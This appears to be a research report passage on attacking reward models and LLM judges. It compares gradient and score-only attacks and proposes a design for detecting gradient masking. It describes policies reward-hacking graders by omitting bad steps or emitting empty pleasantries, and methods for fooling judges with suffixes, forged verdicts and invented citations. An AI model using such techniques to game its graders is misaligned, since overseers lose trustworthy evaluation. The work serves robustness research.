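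Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model with GRPO on the scores of two of these graders. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as the grader, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. To see how much of the gain came from style, they reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The mean score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The policy before training had scored 0.246, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

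The gradient attack and the policy both fooled the small Skywork model, but only the policy fooled the Qwen grader, reaching a reward of 1.0 with 0% accuracy. This doesn't establish masking, because the two searches could make different changes. Details of the experiment also make the result look less like masking.

One problem is the baseline of 0.658. The attack had to insert tokens and could not return the original text, so it was not guaranteed to reach that score. With a single inserted token, the best mean was 0.355. The insertion itself seems to have lowered the score, and an attack can end below its starting point for that reason even if it follows a good gradient. A fairer baseline would be the mean score with the same number of random tokens inserted in the same place.

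Tiwari and colleagues give a rough idea of that baseline. They varied the tokens around each inserted sequence and measured the volume under the resulting reward surface, which is larger when nearby sequences score well. For the Qwen grader with 100 tokens, the volume was 1.570 around the optimised sequence and 0.421 around a random one, so the gradient had led the attack to a much higher-scoring region than chance would have. With one token, the two volumes were the same.

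The attack also had the demanding goal of finding one sequence that would raise the average score across all eight solutions. The solutions already averaged 0.658, so no sequence could have added more than 0.342. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the Qwen grader may have weaknesses specific to each solution but no universal ones. The results come from one random seed and eight solutions, and attacking each solution separately might have produced different results.

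### How a minimum can mislead a gradient attack

Tiwari and colleagues credit the lowest-step rule for the Qwen grader's resistance, because under that rule raising one step's score can lower another's. The resistance might mean that the grader is robust to such insertions, or that its gradient is a poor guide to the insertions that work.

The first section's example solution, with step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, gets 0.2 under this rule. A small change to the first or third score leaves the minimum at 0.2, so the derivative with respect to each of those scores is 0, while the derivative with respect to the second is 1. The gradient therefore reaches the inserted tokens only through the second score, and the attack gets no information about how its tokens affect the other two.

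Suppose the attacker can make one of two changes. Change A raises the second step by 0.3 and lowers the third by 0.6. Change B raises the second step by 0.2 and leaves the other steps unchanged. For simplicity, we assume each change has an effect proportional to its size.

| Change | Step scores afterwards | Predicted gain from the gradient | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
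| B | 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The gradient favours A, which achieves nothing, while a score-only attack would try both and keep B. The gradient is correct for tiny changes, and an attack that could apply A gradually would raise the minimum to 0.4 before the third step became the lowest. But tokens can only be changed whole, so taking the minimum adds to the discretisation error that already affects gradient attacks on text.

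Saturation would weaken the gradient further. If the grader is almost certain that the second step is wrong, the derivative of that step's score is close to zero, and taking the minimum removes the gradient from every other step's score. The solution then contributes almost nothing to the attack's search.

A softened minimum gives the attacker some information about all the steps. One common form, with a temperature T, is:

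softmin = −T log Σ exp(−rᵢ / T)

The softened minimum's derivative with respect to a step's score is that step's share of the sum, so lower scores get more weight. With T = 1, the shares in the example are 0.24, 0.49 and 0.27. The predicted gain is 0.49 × 0.3 − 0.27 × 0.6, or about −0.01, for change A and 0.49 × 0.2, or about 0.10, for change B, which is the change that works.

The temperature has to be high enough, because with T = 0.1 the second step's share is 0.997 and the attack favours A again. Engineers who optimise robot movements against formal requirements face the same difficulty, because their objectives also contain many minimums and maximums. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) notes that these can make many gradients zero and recommends softened versions. *STLCG++* (2025) describes the usual practice of starting with a smooth approximation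 and sharpening it as the optimisation proceeds. The tester would still judge the final text by the grader's true minimum.

The minimum can't be the only source of resistance to this attack. Tiwari and colleagues scored the larger Skywork model by its last step, and the gradient attack still raised its mean score by at most 0.065, which they attribute to the model's size. Doubling the number of tokens from 50 to 100 didn't help the attack. Success that doesn't grow with the permitted change is a warning sign, though not a conclusive one here because the attack had to use exactly the given number of tokens. A weak search may still explain the small gain. The paper reports no policy training on this grader, so there is no score-only search to compare with.

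### How the policy escaped the minimum

The policy that fooled the Qwen grader could leave out bad steps instead of raising their scores. The overall score is the lowest step score, so removing a step can never reduce it if the other scores stay the same. In the example, deleting the second step raises the overall score from 0.2 to 0.8, and keeping only the first raises it to 0.9. The trained policy's stock sentence was a single harmless step, the fewest it could give.

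The policy's success reveals a flaw in the grader, which measures the absence of errors rather than progress towards an answer. The gradient attack could not delete steps, so it would have missed this exploit even with perfect gradients.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of exploit with a different grader. They trained a process reward model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on human labels for individual steps and used it to train language models. When a policy was optimised for the sum of its step scores, training collapsed by step 25. In one example, the sum favoured steps that only planned the solution over steps that attempted it. Replacing the sum with a softened minimum kept training stable for much longer, but reward hacking still appeared at step 270. The policy learned to give irrelevant pleasantries or empty responses.

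According to Cheng and colleagues, the exploit works because a process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point. A harmless opening therefore gets the same score whether or not anything follows it. They prevented the exploit in their runs by using the correct answers to a tenth of the problems as an additional reward. Their explanation doesn't involve input gradients, so gradient masking isn't needed to explain the policy's success on the Qwen grader.

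### The missing runs

Gradient masking on the Qwen grader remains possible. Two more attacks could test for it, both using the same eight solutions, position and number of tokens as the original attack.

One test would use a score-only search to swap tokens within the inserted sequence, keeping swaps that raised the mean of the true minimums. A score well above 0.437 with 100 tokens would show that the gradient attack had missed better insertions. A second test would run a gradient attack on a softened minimum. If it matched the score-only search, the lowest-step rule would be the likely reason the original attack failed. If the score-only search succeeded and the softened attack still failed, the cause would more likely be something else, such as the conversion of token mixtures into real tokens. If both failed, robustness to this kind of insertion would become more plausible, but the attacks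 might also have failed because a shared sequence is too restrictive.

With one inserted token, the search could be exhaustive. The Qwen vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so trying each of them with eight solutions would take about 1.2 million scores. This would find the true maximum and show exactly how far short of it the gradient attack fell when it reached 0.355. Other methods give only a lower bound on that shortfall.

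*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) shows that exhaustive search is practical for one-token answers. The researchers scored every token in the vocabulary as a response to a question, for ten reward models. For longer answers, where exhaustive search would take too much computation, they used GCG, a gradient attack. They modified it because the original version tended to loop on sequences of two to five tokens. They didn't report a test of GCG on single tokens, where they already knew the best answer, so their results don't show how often a gradient attack on a reward model misses the optimum.

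### Later two-way comparisons

No study since then appears to have attacked one reward model both with and without gradients under the same rules. Results from separate studies are a poor substitute because their attacks and success criteria differ. The gradient-based HotFlip attack edited existing answers and succeeded on 88.0% of them for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. The score-only attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* succeeded on up to 100% of responses for what appears to be the same model, but it generated up to 2,048 tokens of its own, and its success was measured against a different reference.

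The closest later comparison is of attacks on a safety guard, a model that decides whether a text is safe. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) tested a guard that its researchers had trained to resist attacks of this kind. A score-guided search with at most 300 queries per item succeeded on 47 of 50 items. The researchers ran GCG on 20 of the items, optimising 20 tokens inside the document for 250 steps, and it succeeded on all 20. With GCG included, at least one attack succeeded on 49 of the 50 items.

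The score-only search didn't outperform GCG, so the result gives no sign of masking. It also doesn't show that GCG was the stronger attack, because 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of about 85%. The two attacks also changed different things. The score-only search altered the wording and arrangement of the inserted material, while GCG altered only a short run of tokens.

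Training the guard reduced the success rate of the score-guided search's first attempt, made before it received any score, from 28% of items to 6%. With 300 queries per item, however, the search fooled the trained guard almost every time. A tester who checked only first attempts would therefore have overestimated the benefit of the training.

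## What attack comparisons on LLM judges show

No experiment appears to have demonstrated gradient masking in an LLM judge. Attacks that use no gradients fool these judges easily, and gradient attacks have often done much worse. But in the published comparisons, either the two attacks were allowed different edits or the gradient attack probably ran on a different model from the judge. In the most suggestive result, a gradient attack scored zero against a judge that reasons before it grades, but there is a simpler explanation than masking.

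Researchers developed both kinds of attack on judges in 2024. Raina, Liusie and Gales found that appending short phrases to a response could greatly inflate its grade, whatever the task. Shi and colleagues built JudgeDeceiver, which uses gradients to optimise a sequence of tokens that makes a judge prefer the attacker's response. It worked better than handwritten instructions. Al Masoud and colleagues selected 45 of 863 works for their survey of judge security, including these two. They accepted preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations, so the survey may miss recent comparisons.

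### Fifteen attacks on the same judges

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a framework called RobustJudge to run 15 attacks on the same judges and texts. Eight are fixed manipulations, such as adding instructions to the response. Three others, AdvEval, PAIR and TAP, repeatedly generate new text and use the judge's grades to decide what to keep. GCG and AutoDAN use gradients to help optimise tokens.

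The table gives success rates on 30 translations, which the judges graded from 1 to 10. The last column is for a fixed manipulation that combines several others without search.

| Judge | AdvEval | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AutoDAN | Fixed combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 86.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 100.0% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 23.3% | 100.0% |
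| Mistral-7B | 90.0% | 86.7% | 93.3% | 40.0% | 23.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 90.0% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 36.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.3% | 66.7% | 23.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 96.7% |

On average, the three attacks that used the judge's grades led the two gradient attacks by 32 to 71 percentage points, depending on the judge. The gradients probably came from a different model, so this gap may not suggest masking as it would with image classifiers. Li, Xu and colleagues reached every judge through an official interface or a hosted service, and such services don't normally return gradients. They attribute the gradient attacks' weak results partly to poor transfer between models. A transferred attack can fail because the two models have different weaknesses, so we can't infer anything about the judge's own gradients from its failure. The published rates don't separate direct attacks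 from transferred ones.

The attacks also differed in what they could write. GCG added a run of tokens to the original translation, while PAIR produced whole passages of new text. To save computation, the researchers limited the number of iterations for the search-based attacks. The fixed combination beat GCG by 47 to 90 points without any search, so GCG was a weak attack in this setting, whether or not the judges' gradients were masked.

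The success condition is another difficulty. An attack counted as successful if it raised the grade, rescaled to 0 to 1, by more than it raised an automatic measure of the text's quality. On OpenChat-3.5, the published figures imply the same average rise in measured quality, 0.26, for each of the 15 attacks, although the attacks changed the text in very different ways. The measure therefore probably didn't capture each attack's effect on quality. The unadjusted grades avoid this problem and still show a gap between attacks. PAIR raised OpenChat-3.5's average grade by 6.8 points out of 10, while GCG lowered it by 0.1.

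The gap between attacks can disappear when the judge compares texts instead of grading them. Llama-3.3-70B always picked a reference translation over an attacked one, whether the attack was PAIR or GCG.

### Hosted judges

An outside tester can run only score-only and transferred attacks against a hosted judge. Li, Xu and colleagues tested PAI-Judge, a commercial service run by Alibaba, and found that PAIR and the fixed manipulations had little effect. A tester who stopped there would have called the service robust. But when they added a long meaningless suffix to the text from PAIR, it received an overall grade of 8.0, compared with 2.0 for the fixed manipulations.

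Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, sent the same attack text to eight judges, including JEV, a hosted judge that returns probabilities for questions defined in advance. An adaptive search fooled JEV on 5 of 50 requests and GPT-6 Astra on 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The search also used different feedback for each judge. JEV returned its own probabilities, but the service that provided GPT-6 Astra didn't pass on token probabilities, so the researchers had the model write a probability in its reply.

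JEV's robustness depended on the task. When it screened requests for harmful content, forged verdicts and other forged fields in the input never got a blocked request through. The same kind of forgery made it pass 19% to 29% of the phishing emails it had flagged. The failure of a score-only attack on one task is therefore poor evidence that the judge is robust on another.

### Strings from a model's own predictions

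*AdvJudge-Zero* attacks judges that answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. The decision depends on the margin between two logits:

F = logit(No) − logit(Yes)

A positive F means that the judge rejects the solution. The attack looks for short strings that make F negative:

1. Give the model a question and a cue to write the final step of a solution.
2. Collect likely continuations with a beam search. It keeps the 300 most probable single tokens, then 200 two-token strings, and so on down to five strings of seven tokens.
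3. Put each string into the full judging prompt in place of the solution, and keep those that make F negative.
4. Repeat this for 50 questions, and rank the strings by how many questions they work on.

Each question yields up to 690 strings, so the search tests at most 34,500 in total. It uses no gradients, but it isn't strictly score-only because it needs the model's next-token probabilities to propose strings. It uses the margin only to test the finished strings and break ties in the ranking, not to guide the beam search. A "Yes" or "No" would be enough for the test.

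In 22 of the 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four problem sets, the strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of items. An item counted if any string in the pool worked, so the success rate depends on the size of the pool. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the top-ranked string fooled the judge on 32.7% of items, the top ten on 61.5%, and all 936 on 99.85%. Ten strings that earlier researchers had picked by hand fooled it on 68.0%. The search's advantage here came from having many more strings, although ten chosen to work on different items might have done better than the top ten.

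The permitted edits also affect the success rate. In those tests, the strings replaced the whole solution and fooled Qwen3-30B on every item. When the researchers instead appended strings to a wrong solution, they fooled Llama-3.2-3B on 27.5% of items and the Qwen and Gemma judges, including Qwen3-30B, on at most 23%. Smaller pools of strings may explain part of the drop. Even so, a tester who compared the replacement search with a gradient attack that could only append tokens might see a gap of more than 70 percentage points unrelated to gradients.

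The main experiments in *AdvJudge-Zero* don't include a gradient attack on the same judges. They compare the discovered strings with GCG's only by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. The discovered strings have perplexities between 1 and 100, while GCG's are between a million and 100 million. The low perplexity supports the idea that a policy could stumble on the discovered strings during training, but the comparison doesn't show whether the judges' gradients would have led to the same weaknesses.

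### When borrowed strings beat a direct search

Strings from general-purpose models also fooled Omni-Judge, a specialised judge of mathematical answers, on 96% to nearly 100% of items in three of the four sets. A direct search of Omni-Judge's own predictions did far worse. It produced 526 strings that the judge accepted, but 491 of them contained the reference answer to at least one test question, so accepting them could be correct. The other 35 were each accepted on only one question.

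The direct search did badly because Omni-Judge tends to predict plausible answers and so rarely generates the kind of string that fools it. In image research, a transferred attack that beats a direct one is a warning sign of gradient masking, as it was for thermometer encoding, but that reasoning doesn't apply here because neither search used gradients.

The same thing happened after the researchers hardened Qwen3-30B by fine-tuning it to reject the discovered strings. A new search using the hardened judge's own predictions found no string that fooled it, but a pool of 3,954 new strings from two other models fooled it on about 10% of items. The hardening had greatly improved the judge, though less than the direct search suggested.

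Borrowed strings fooled another specialised judge, general-verifier, on less than 4% of items in every set. Ten new strings that imitated the layout of this judge's own prompt fooled it on 32% of 100 MATH problems, but on only 1% of 100 easier school problems. The borrowed strings had rarely worked because they were poorly matched to the judge.

Training runs and attacks with borrowed strings gave conflicting results for two judges. The strings mostly missed general-verifier's faults, but all five training runs that used it as the reward ended in reward hacking, and about half of the 8,000 responses in each run were wrong answers that the judge accepted. The strings often fooled Omni-Judge, but a small policy trained on its verdicts never learned to write them. These results give evidence both for and against testing a grader by training on it.

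### A gradient attack and a score-only attack on one judge

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing attacks on judges. It introduces BITE, a score-only attack that chooses among eight kinds of edit, such as making an answer longer, more cheerful or more heavily formatted. In each of 25 rounds, BITE picks one of the three best answers so far and estimates how much each edit would raise its grade. It favours edits with a high estimate and edits it has rarely tried. A separate language model then makes the chosen edit, and BITE uses the judge's new grade to update its estimates.

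Yang and colleagues also ran JudgeDeceiver. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 2.000 after 600 steps, slightly more than BITE's 1.905 after 25 rounds. On a reasoning judge, JudgeDeceiver scored 0.000 at every budget, while BITE scored 1.997. Yang and colleagues attribute JudgeDeceiver's zero scores to the reasoning trace, the text the judge writes before its verdict.

The score-only attack works on both judges, but the gradient attack works on one and fails completely on the other. Gradient masking would produce this pattern. Qwen3-8B serves as a rough reference grader, though the reasoning judge with its reasoning switched off would be a better one.

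But the two attacks could make different edits. JudgeDeceiver optimises a sequence of inserted tokens, while BITE can rewrite the whole answer. Some of BITE's edits go beyond style, such as adding an invented citation or a claim that earlier evaluators approved of the answer.

The set of edits available to BITE seems to matter more than its method of learning from grades. Across all judges and datasets, BITE's final answers scored an average of only 0.105 points higher than those of a version that picked its edits at random, and 0.393 points higher than those from repeated plain rewriting. All three methods kept their best results over 25 rounds, so lucky grades alone are unlikely to explain the differences. A gradient attack without access to the same edits lacks much of what made BITE effective.

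### Why sampled reasoning blocks the usual gradient

A reasoning judge gives a gradient attack a further problem, because sampled text stands between the answer and the verdict. Let x be the submitted answer, z the reasoning that the judge writes, and v the verdict that the attacker wants. The probability of v is a sum over everything the judge might write:

P(v|x) = Σ P(z|x) P(v|x, z)

The derivative with respect to the answer's embeddings has two parts, and the second uses the same identity for logarithms as reinforcement learning:

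∇P(v|x) = E[∇P(v|x, z)] + E[P(v|x, z) ∇ log P(z|x)]

An edit can affect the verdict directly, with the reasoning unchanged, and indirectly, by changing which reasoning the judge writes. An attack that tries to raise the probability of the verdict while holding one piece of reasoning fixed accounts for only the direct effect. An attack that omits the reasoning optimises a verdict the judge would never give in normal use.

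Suppose a judge writes favourable reasoning about a bad answer 30% of the time and critical reasoning the other 70%. It approves the answer with probability 0.99 after favourable reasoning and 0.01 after critical reasoning, so the overall chance of approval is 0.304. An edit raises the chance of favourable reasoning to 40% but doesn't change the chance of approval after either kind of reasoning. The overall chance of approval rises to 0.402. The part of the derivative that holds the reasoning fixed is zero, and the whole gain of 0.098 comes from the part that measures how the edit changes the reasoning.

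Averaging the gradient over many runs, the usual remedy for randomised image defences, doesn't help if the attack holds the judge's reasoning fixed in each run. In this example, every one of those gradients is zero. Averaging works for random resizing because the chosen size doesn't depend on the image, so the second part of the gradient is zero. For a judge, that part can be nonzero because the reasoning depends on the answer being scored.

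An attacker with the judge's weights can estimate the second part the way reinforcement learning estimates its gradient, by sampling reasoning and differentiating its log probability, here with respect to the answer's embeddings. In the example, about ten samples would reduce the standard error to half the size of the effect. Real reasoning would probably need many more samples, because it runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens and most of the variation in its wording is unrelated to the verdict.

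A similar technique already exists for attacks on chat models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, includes GCG-REINFORCE, which extends GCG with the reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE. The attack samples the chat model's replies and steers its search towards inputs whose replies a judge rates as harmful. Against a reasoning judge, it would instead sample the judge's reasoning and verdict and use the grade as the score.

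JudgeDeceiver's score of zero is therefore weak evidence of masking. A useless gradient wouldn't necessarily stop an attack like GCG, which also measures each candidate's loss. But if that loss is computed for a verdict with no reasoning before it, or with reasoning that the judge wouldn't write for the edited answer, then neither accurate measurement nor more computation would help. This fits the score of zero at every budget. Under Goodfellow's broad definition, sampled reasoning could still count as masking if it made the judge's gradient too noisy to use. Testing that would require an attack that includes both parts of the derivative.

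### Whether reasoning protects a judge

Reasoning could also make a judge harder to fool, in which case a gradient attack's failure would reflect robustness rather than gradient masking. The evidence that reasoning has this effect is mixed. BITE raised the average scores from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, by 1.909 and 1.356, compared with 1.347 for Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason in this way. In a separate test on reviews of research papers, the final score from o3-mini was only 0.24 above its starting point, while the score from DeepSeek-R1 was 1.96 higher.

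Li, Xu and colleagues found no clear advantage either. In their comparison of judge models, attacks succeeded 75.2% of the time on DeepSeek-R1, 71.3% on GPT-4o and 69.0% on JudgeLM-13B, a model trained specifically for judging. Successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1 also tended to cause larger grading errors.

In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of judges of AI agents, extra reasoning made the judges more robust to weak changes of style and, to a limited extent, to invented claims of progress. Some other defences made manipulation less effective but also lowered recall by 10 to 20 points, meaning the judges missed more genuine successes. A judge that has merely become stricter can look robust in an attack comparison because it gives fewer high grades overall.

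Reasoning can also create weaknesses. The training runs that exploited general-verifier used solutions that were cut off or contained no answer. The judge supplied the missing answer in its written explanation and then approved the solution. A gradient attack that held the explanation fixed could not find this fault, because the error arises there.

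## How to design a comparison that could settle the question

No published study appears to have attacked the same reward model or LLM judge with and without gradients under the same rules, while also ruling out explanations other than gradient masking for any difference in results. The necessary checks have been used separately, mostly in research on image classifiers. The design below is new to this report. It combines those checks and adapts them to text, and nobody seems to have run it as a whole.

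### Two attacks that differ only in the gradient

Both attacks should have the same feasible set, objective, starting texts, success condition and compute budget. Suppose the grader is a reward model and the starting texts are rejected answers. The tester fixes a list of 64 replacement tokens for each position, and either attack may replace up to ten tokens from these lists. At each step, both attacks score a batch of one-token swaps and make the best one if it raises the score. Only the choice of batch differs:

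- The gradient attack estimates the effect of every allowed swap, shortlists the best tenth, and scores 32 random swaps from the shortlist. It breaks ties at random.
- The score-only attack scores 35 random swaps from the full lists. The three extra queries match the computation that the other attack spends on its gradient.

If the gradient contains no information, the gradient attack becomes a random search and roughly ties with the score-only attack. If the gradient is misleading, the gradient attack does worse than random search. Masking therefore removes the gradient attack's usual lead, but the score-only attack doesn't necessarily win.

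An attack succeeds if the edited answer outscores the chosen answer under the grader's ordinary scoring, and human raters confirm that the edits didn't improve it. Some graders have no chosen answer to compare with. For these, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models*, offer a condition that suits any score with a maximum M:

f(x′) > f(x) + γ(M − f(x))

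Here f(x) is the original score, f(x′) is the score after the attack, and γ is the share of the gap between the original score and the maximum score that the attack must close. With γ = 0.5, an input that scores 40 out of 100 must rise above 70.

The tester should report attack success as a curve against the number of queries, because a result at a single budget can make a model look more robust than it is. On the undefended ImageNet classifier that SPSA broke completely, Uesato and colleagues found that another score-only attack, ZOO, left 72% accuracy with 256 gradient estimates per step but only 10% with 8,192. Some attacks also need a separate run for each point on the curve. Croce and Hein's version of PGD, for example, sets its step sizes according to its total budget, so a longer run makes slower progress at first but ends with a higher loss.

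### A reference grader and a deliberately masked one

The tester also runs both attacks on a reference grader and measures how much the gap between the attacks changes from that grader to the one being tested. In the experiments by Tamber and colleagues, for example, masked-language-model swaps already did slightly better than HotFlip before any adversarial training.

A second control shows whether the test can detect masking. The tester takes the reference grader and spoils its gradients while leaving its scores almost unchanged. Uesato and colleagues note that replacing a classifier's softmax with a hard maximum removes the gradient but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can also work, since it reverses the rescaling that repairs saturated gradients. The tester can quickly confirm that this kind of masking has worked by measuring the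 share of gradient entries equal to zero, as Croce and Hein did.

For a reward model, three altered versions would be useful:

- **Fine rounding.** The grader rounds its score to the nearest 0.01. The derivative is zero almost everywhere, but a swap that raises the score by 0.1 is still visible to a score-only attack.
- **A ripple.** The grader adds 0.01 × sin(1000u) to its score, where u is the sum of the first coordinate of every token's embedding. This changes no score by more than 0.01 but can add up to 10 to the slope in that coordinate. The gradient is nonzero but mostly meaningless, which is probably closer to what training would produce.
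- **Coarse rounding.** The grader rounds its score to a whole number. This hides small improvements from both attacks and shows what uninformative scores look like.

If the gradient attack keeps its lead on the first two versions, the test can't detect masking, so finding none in the trained grader wouldn't show that it is absent. The test is likely to fail this way if the gradient attack barely beats random search on the reference grader, as HotFlip did.

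### Edit sets with known answers

If the edit set is small enough, the tester can score every text in it. For example, if an attack may change up to two of eight chosen positions, with 64 possible replacements for each, the set contains 1 + 512 + 114,688 = 115,201 texts, including the original. Scoring them all gives the true maximum, and therefore the exact obscurity of the grader to each attack within this set. Allowing two swaps instead of one also includes cases where two swaps help together but neither helps alone. Allowing a third would make the set about 128 times as large.

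Larger sets need another way to guarantee that a fooling input exists. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed one for image classifiers:

1. Sample altered images well inside the permitted distance from an original, and others at exactly that distance.
2. Keep the network but replace its last layer with a new one that separates the two groups perfectly. Skip the image if no such layer exists.
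3. Run the attack on the new classifier. Every image in the outer group is now an adversarial example, so a failure must be the attack's fault.
4. Try about as many random images as the attack made queries. If random sampling also succeeds, the test is too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences and required the attack to succeed at least 95% of the time. Eleven evaluations failed. In one, the attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time, because the code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded every time. It also reduced the real defence's accuracy from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

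The test also passed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluation gave it the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one, so the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an evaluation to be sound.

Many reward models also end in a linear layer, so the method should work on them too. The tester could retrain that layer to give high scores to a few texts with exactly ten swaps and low scores to many texts with fewer. Those few texts might be too hard for any attack to find, so the tester would have to adjust how many there are until a good attack succeeds and random search doesn't.

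### A repaired gradient attack

If masking caused the gradient attack to fail, repairing the gradient should make the attack succeed. For the rounded graders, the obvious repair is to differentiate the unrounded score. But for a trained grader, nobody knows in advance what is wrong with the gradient.

One general repair is to rank swaps with the reference grader's gradient and then score them with the trained grader. Papernot and colleagues did something similar when they attacked a distilled classifier through its undistilled counterpart. The repair doesn't change the attack on the reference grader, so any gain on the trained grader can't come from a generally better attack. A gain means that the trained grader can still be fooled in ways the attack missed when it used that grader's own gradient.

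If there is no gain, the result is harder to interpret, because training may have moved the grader's weaknesses elsewhere. In that case, the tester can estimate a smoothed gradient from many small changes to the embeddings. Smoothing might help the attack on any grader, so the tester has to try it on both graders and compare the gains.

### Gradient descent and SPSA on embeddings

Discretisation error disappears if PGD and SPSA both alter the embeddings directly, keeping every vector within the same distance of its starting point. For an LLM judge, the score can be the log-odds of the desired verdict.

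How many queries an attack needs depends on how many numbers it may change. A model with 3,072 numbers per embedding represents a 200-token answer with 614,400 numbers, more than twice as many as in the ImageNet pictures that Uesato and colleagues attacked. In their main setting, SPSA could use up to 1.6 million queries per item. Restricting both attacks to ten tokens leaves 30,720 numbers, so fewer queries should be enough.

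If PGD needs far fewer queries than SPSA on both the reference grader and the trained one, the gradients are useful near the starting texts. If PGD's advantage disappears only on the trained grader, masking is the likely cause.

The embedding test can show whether gradients are usable, but not whether any text fools the grader, because there may be no token near the vectors that fool it. Tamber and colleagues' results suggest that robustness to embedding changes and robustness to text changes can differ. They trained a reward model to resist small changes to its embeddings. At medium strength, this training lowered attack success rates only from 93.3% to 89.0% for random edits, from 95.3% to 92.7% for HotFlip, and from 99.3% to 98.0% for masked-model swaps.

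### Graders that score images

Graders that score images avoid this problem, because every small change to an image gives another image. Some are reward models for image generators, such as ImageReward, HPS and PickScore. *ImageReward* (2023) compares all three for choosing the best of 64 images and for fine-tuning a generator. Others are image-quality models, which predict how people would rate a picture. No matched comparison of gradient and score-only attacks appears to exist for the reward models, but several studies have attacked image-quality models.

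In *Guardians of Image Quality*, the broadest comparison, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024) tested 25 defences for image-quality models with nine gradient attacks and five score-only ones, including Square Attack. Without a defence, the average change in the score was 60.25% of the model's score range.

| Defence | Attack ignores the defence | Attack includes the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring the image | 9.78% | 88.30% |
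| DISCO, a neural network that cleans the image | 8.59% | 55.27% |
| Differentiable version of JPEG compression | 11.87% | 32.40% |
| Ordinary JPEG compression | 10.62% | Not tested |

Mirroring looked like one of the best defences until the researchers adapted their attacks to it. This isn't masking, because gradients pass through mirroring. Ordinary JPEG compression is a more likely case of masking, but the researchers adapted their attacks only to differentiable defences, and ordinary JPEG isn't differentiable. A score-only attack could have queried the whole system, as SPSA did when it broke the same defence for a classifier.

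The published averages combine gradient and score-only attacks, so they don't show which kind was stronger. The comparison also wasn't matched, because Gushchin and colleagues used 1,000 images for gradient attacks and 50 for score-only ones, and the attacks had different limits on how they could change an image.

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that trains a model to have small gradients, which makes it an obvious candidate for masking. The defence has a sound basis, because if every pixel value can change by at most a small ε, the score can change by at most about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. But this approximation holds only near the original image, so a model could become flat there and stay steep a little further away.

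The table shows the typical change in score (the root mean square) on a 100-point scale for two of their four models. FGSM is a one-step gradient attack. The Perceptual Attack also follows the gradient but is designed to keep the change invisible. The last two attacks use changes that the researchers computed on other models.

| Attack | HyperIQA, ordinary | HyperIQA, small gradients | MANIQA, ordinary | MANIQA, small gradients |
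|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19.17 | 7.89 | 15.55 | 6.56 |
| Perceptual Attack | 6.36 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Transferred universal change | 10.58 | 8.13 | 5.80 | 5.59 |
| Transferred changes for each image | 13.70 | 10.11 | 7.76 | 6.68 |

FGSM was stronger than both transferred attacks on the ordinary HyperIQA but weaker than both after the training, which is a classic warning sign of gradient masking. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement against transferred attacks to those attacks being weaker to begin with, which left less room for improvement. That doesn't explain why the order reversed. However, each attack had its own settings, and a one-step attack is a poor test of whether gradients are useful.

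The MANIQA results show why the reference grader is necessary. The Perceptual Attack barely moved the trained model's score, but it had also failed on the ordinary model, so this result alone is not good evidence of masking.

Transferred attacks can't replace a score-only attack here. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) reports that changes computed for one image-quality model didn't mislead others. Yang, Liu and colleagues attacked an ordinary HyperIQA with up to 8,000 queries per image, which lowered the correlation between its rankings and human rankings from 0.854 to 0.406. Three transferred attacks left the correlation between 0.665 and 0.821.

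Score-only attacks also need more care on image graders than on classifiers. In a preliminary experiment by the same team, random noise changed a classifier's answer 92.6% of the time but moved HyperIQA's score by only 2.09 points out of 100.

The missing experiment would be easy to run, because four researchers worked on both the defence and the score-only attack, and both studies used HyperIQA and the same collection of photographs. Running the score-only attack and PGD on both the ordinary model and the version trained with the defence, with the same limit on how much each pixel can change, would come close to the design proposed here.

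### How to read the results

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gradient attack's lead shrinks or reverses after training. It also shrinks on the deliberately masked grader, and a repair restores it. | Gradient masking |
| Both attacks succeed less often at every budget, exhaustive search finds fewer fooling texts, and the repair gains little. | Real robustness |
| The score-only attack leads by about the same amount on the reference and trained graders, and the gradient attack misses many fooling texts in the small edit sets of both. | A weak gradient attack |
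| The score-only attack fails with the reported scores but succeeds with unrounded scores or token probabilities. | Uninformative scores |
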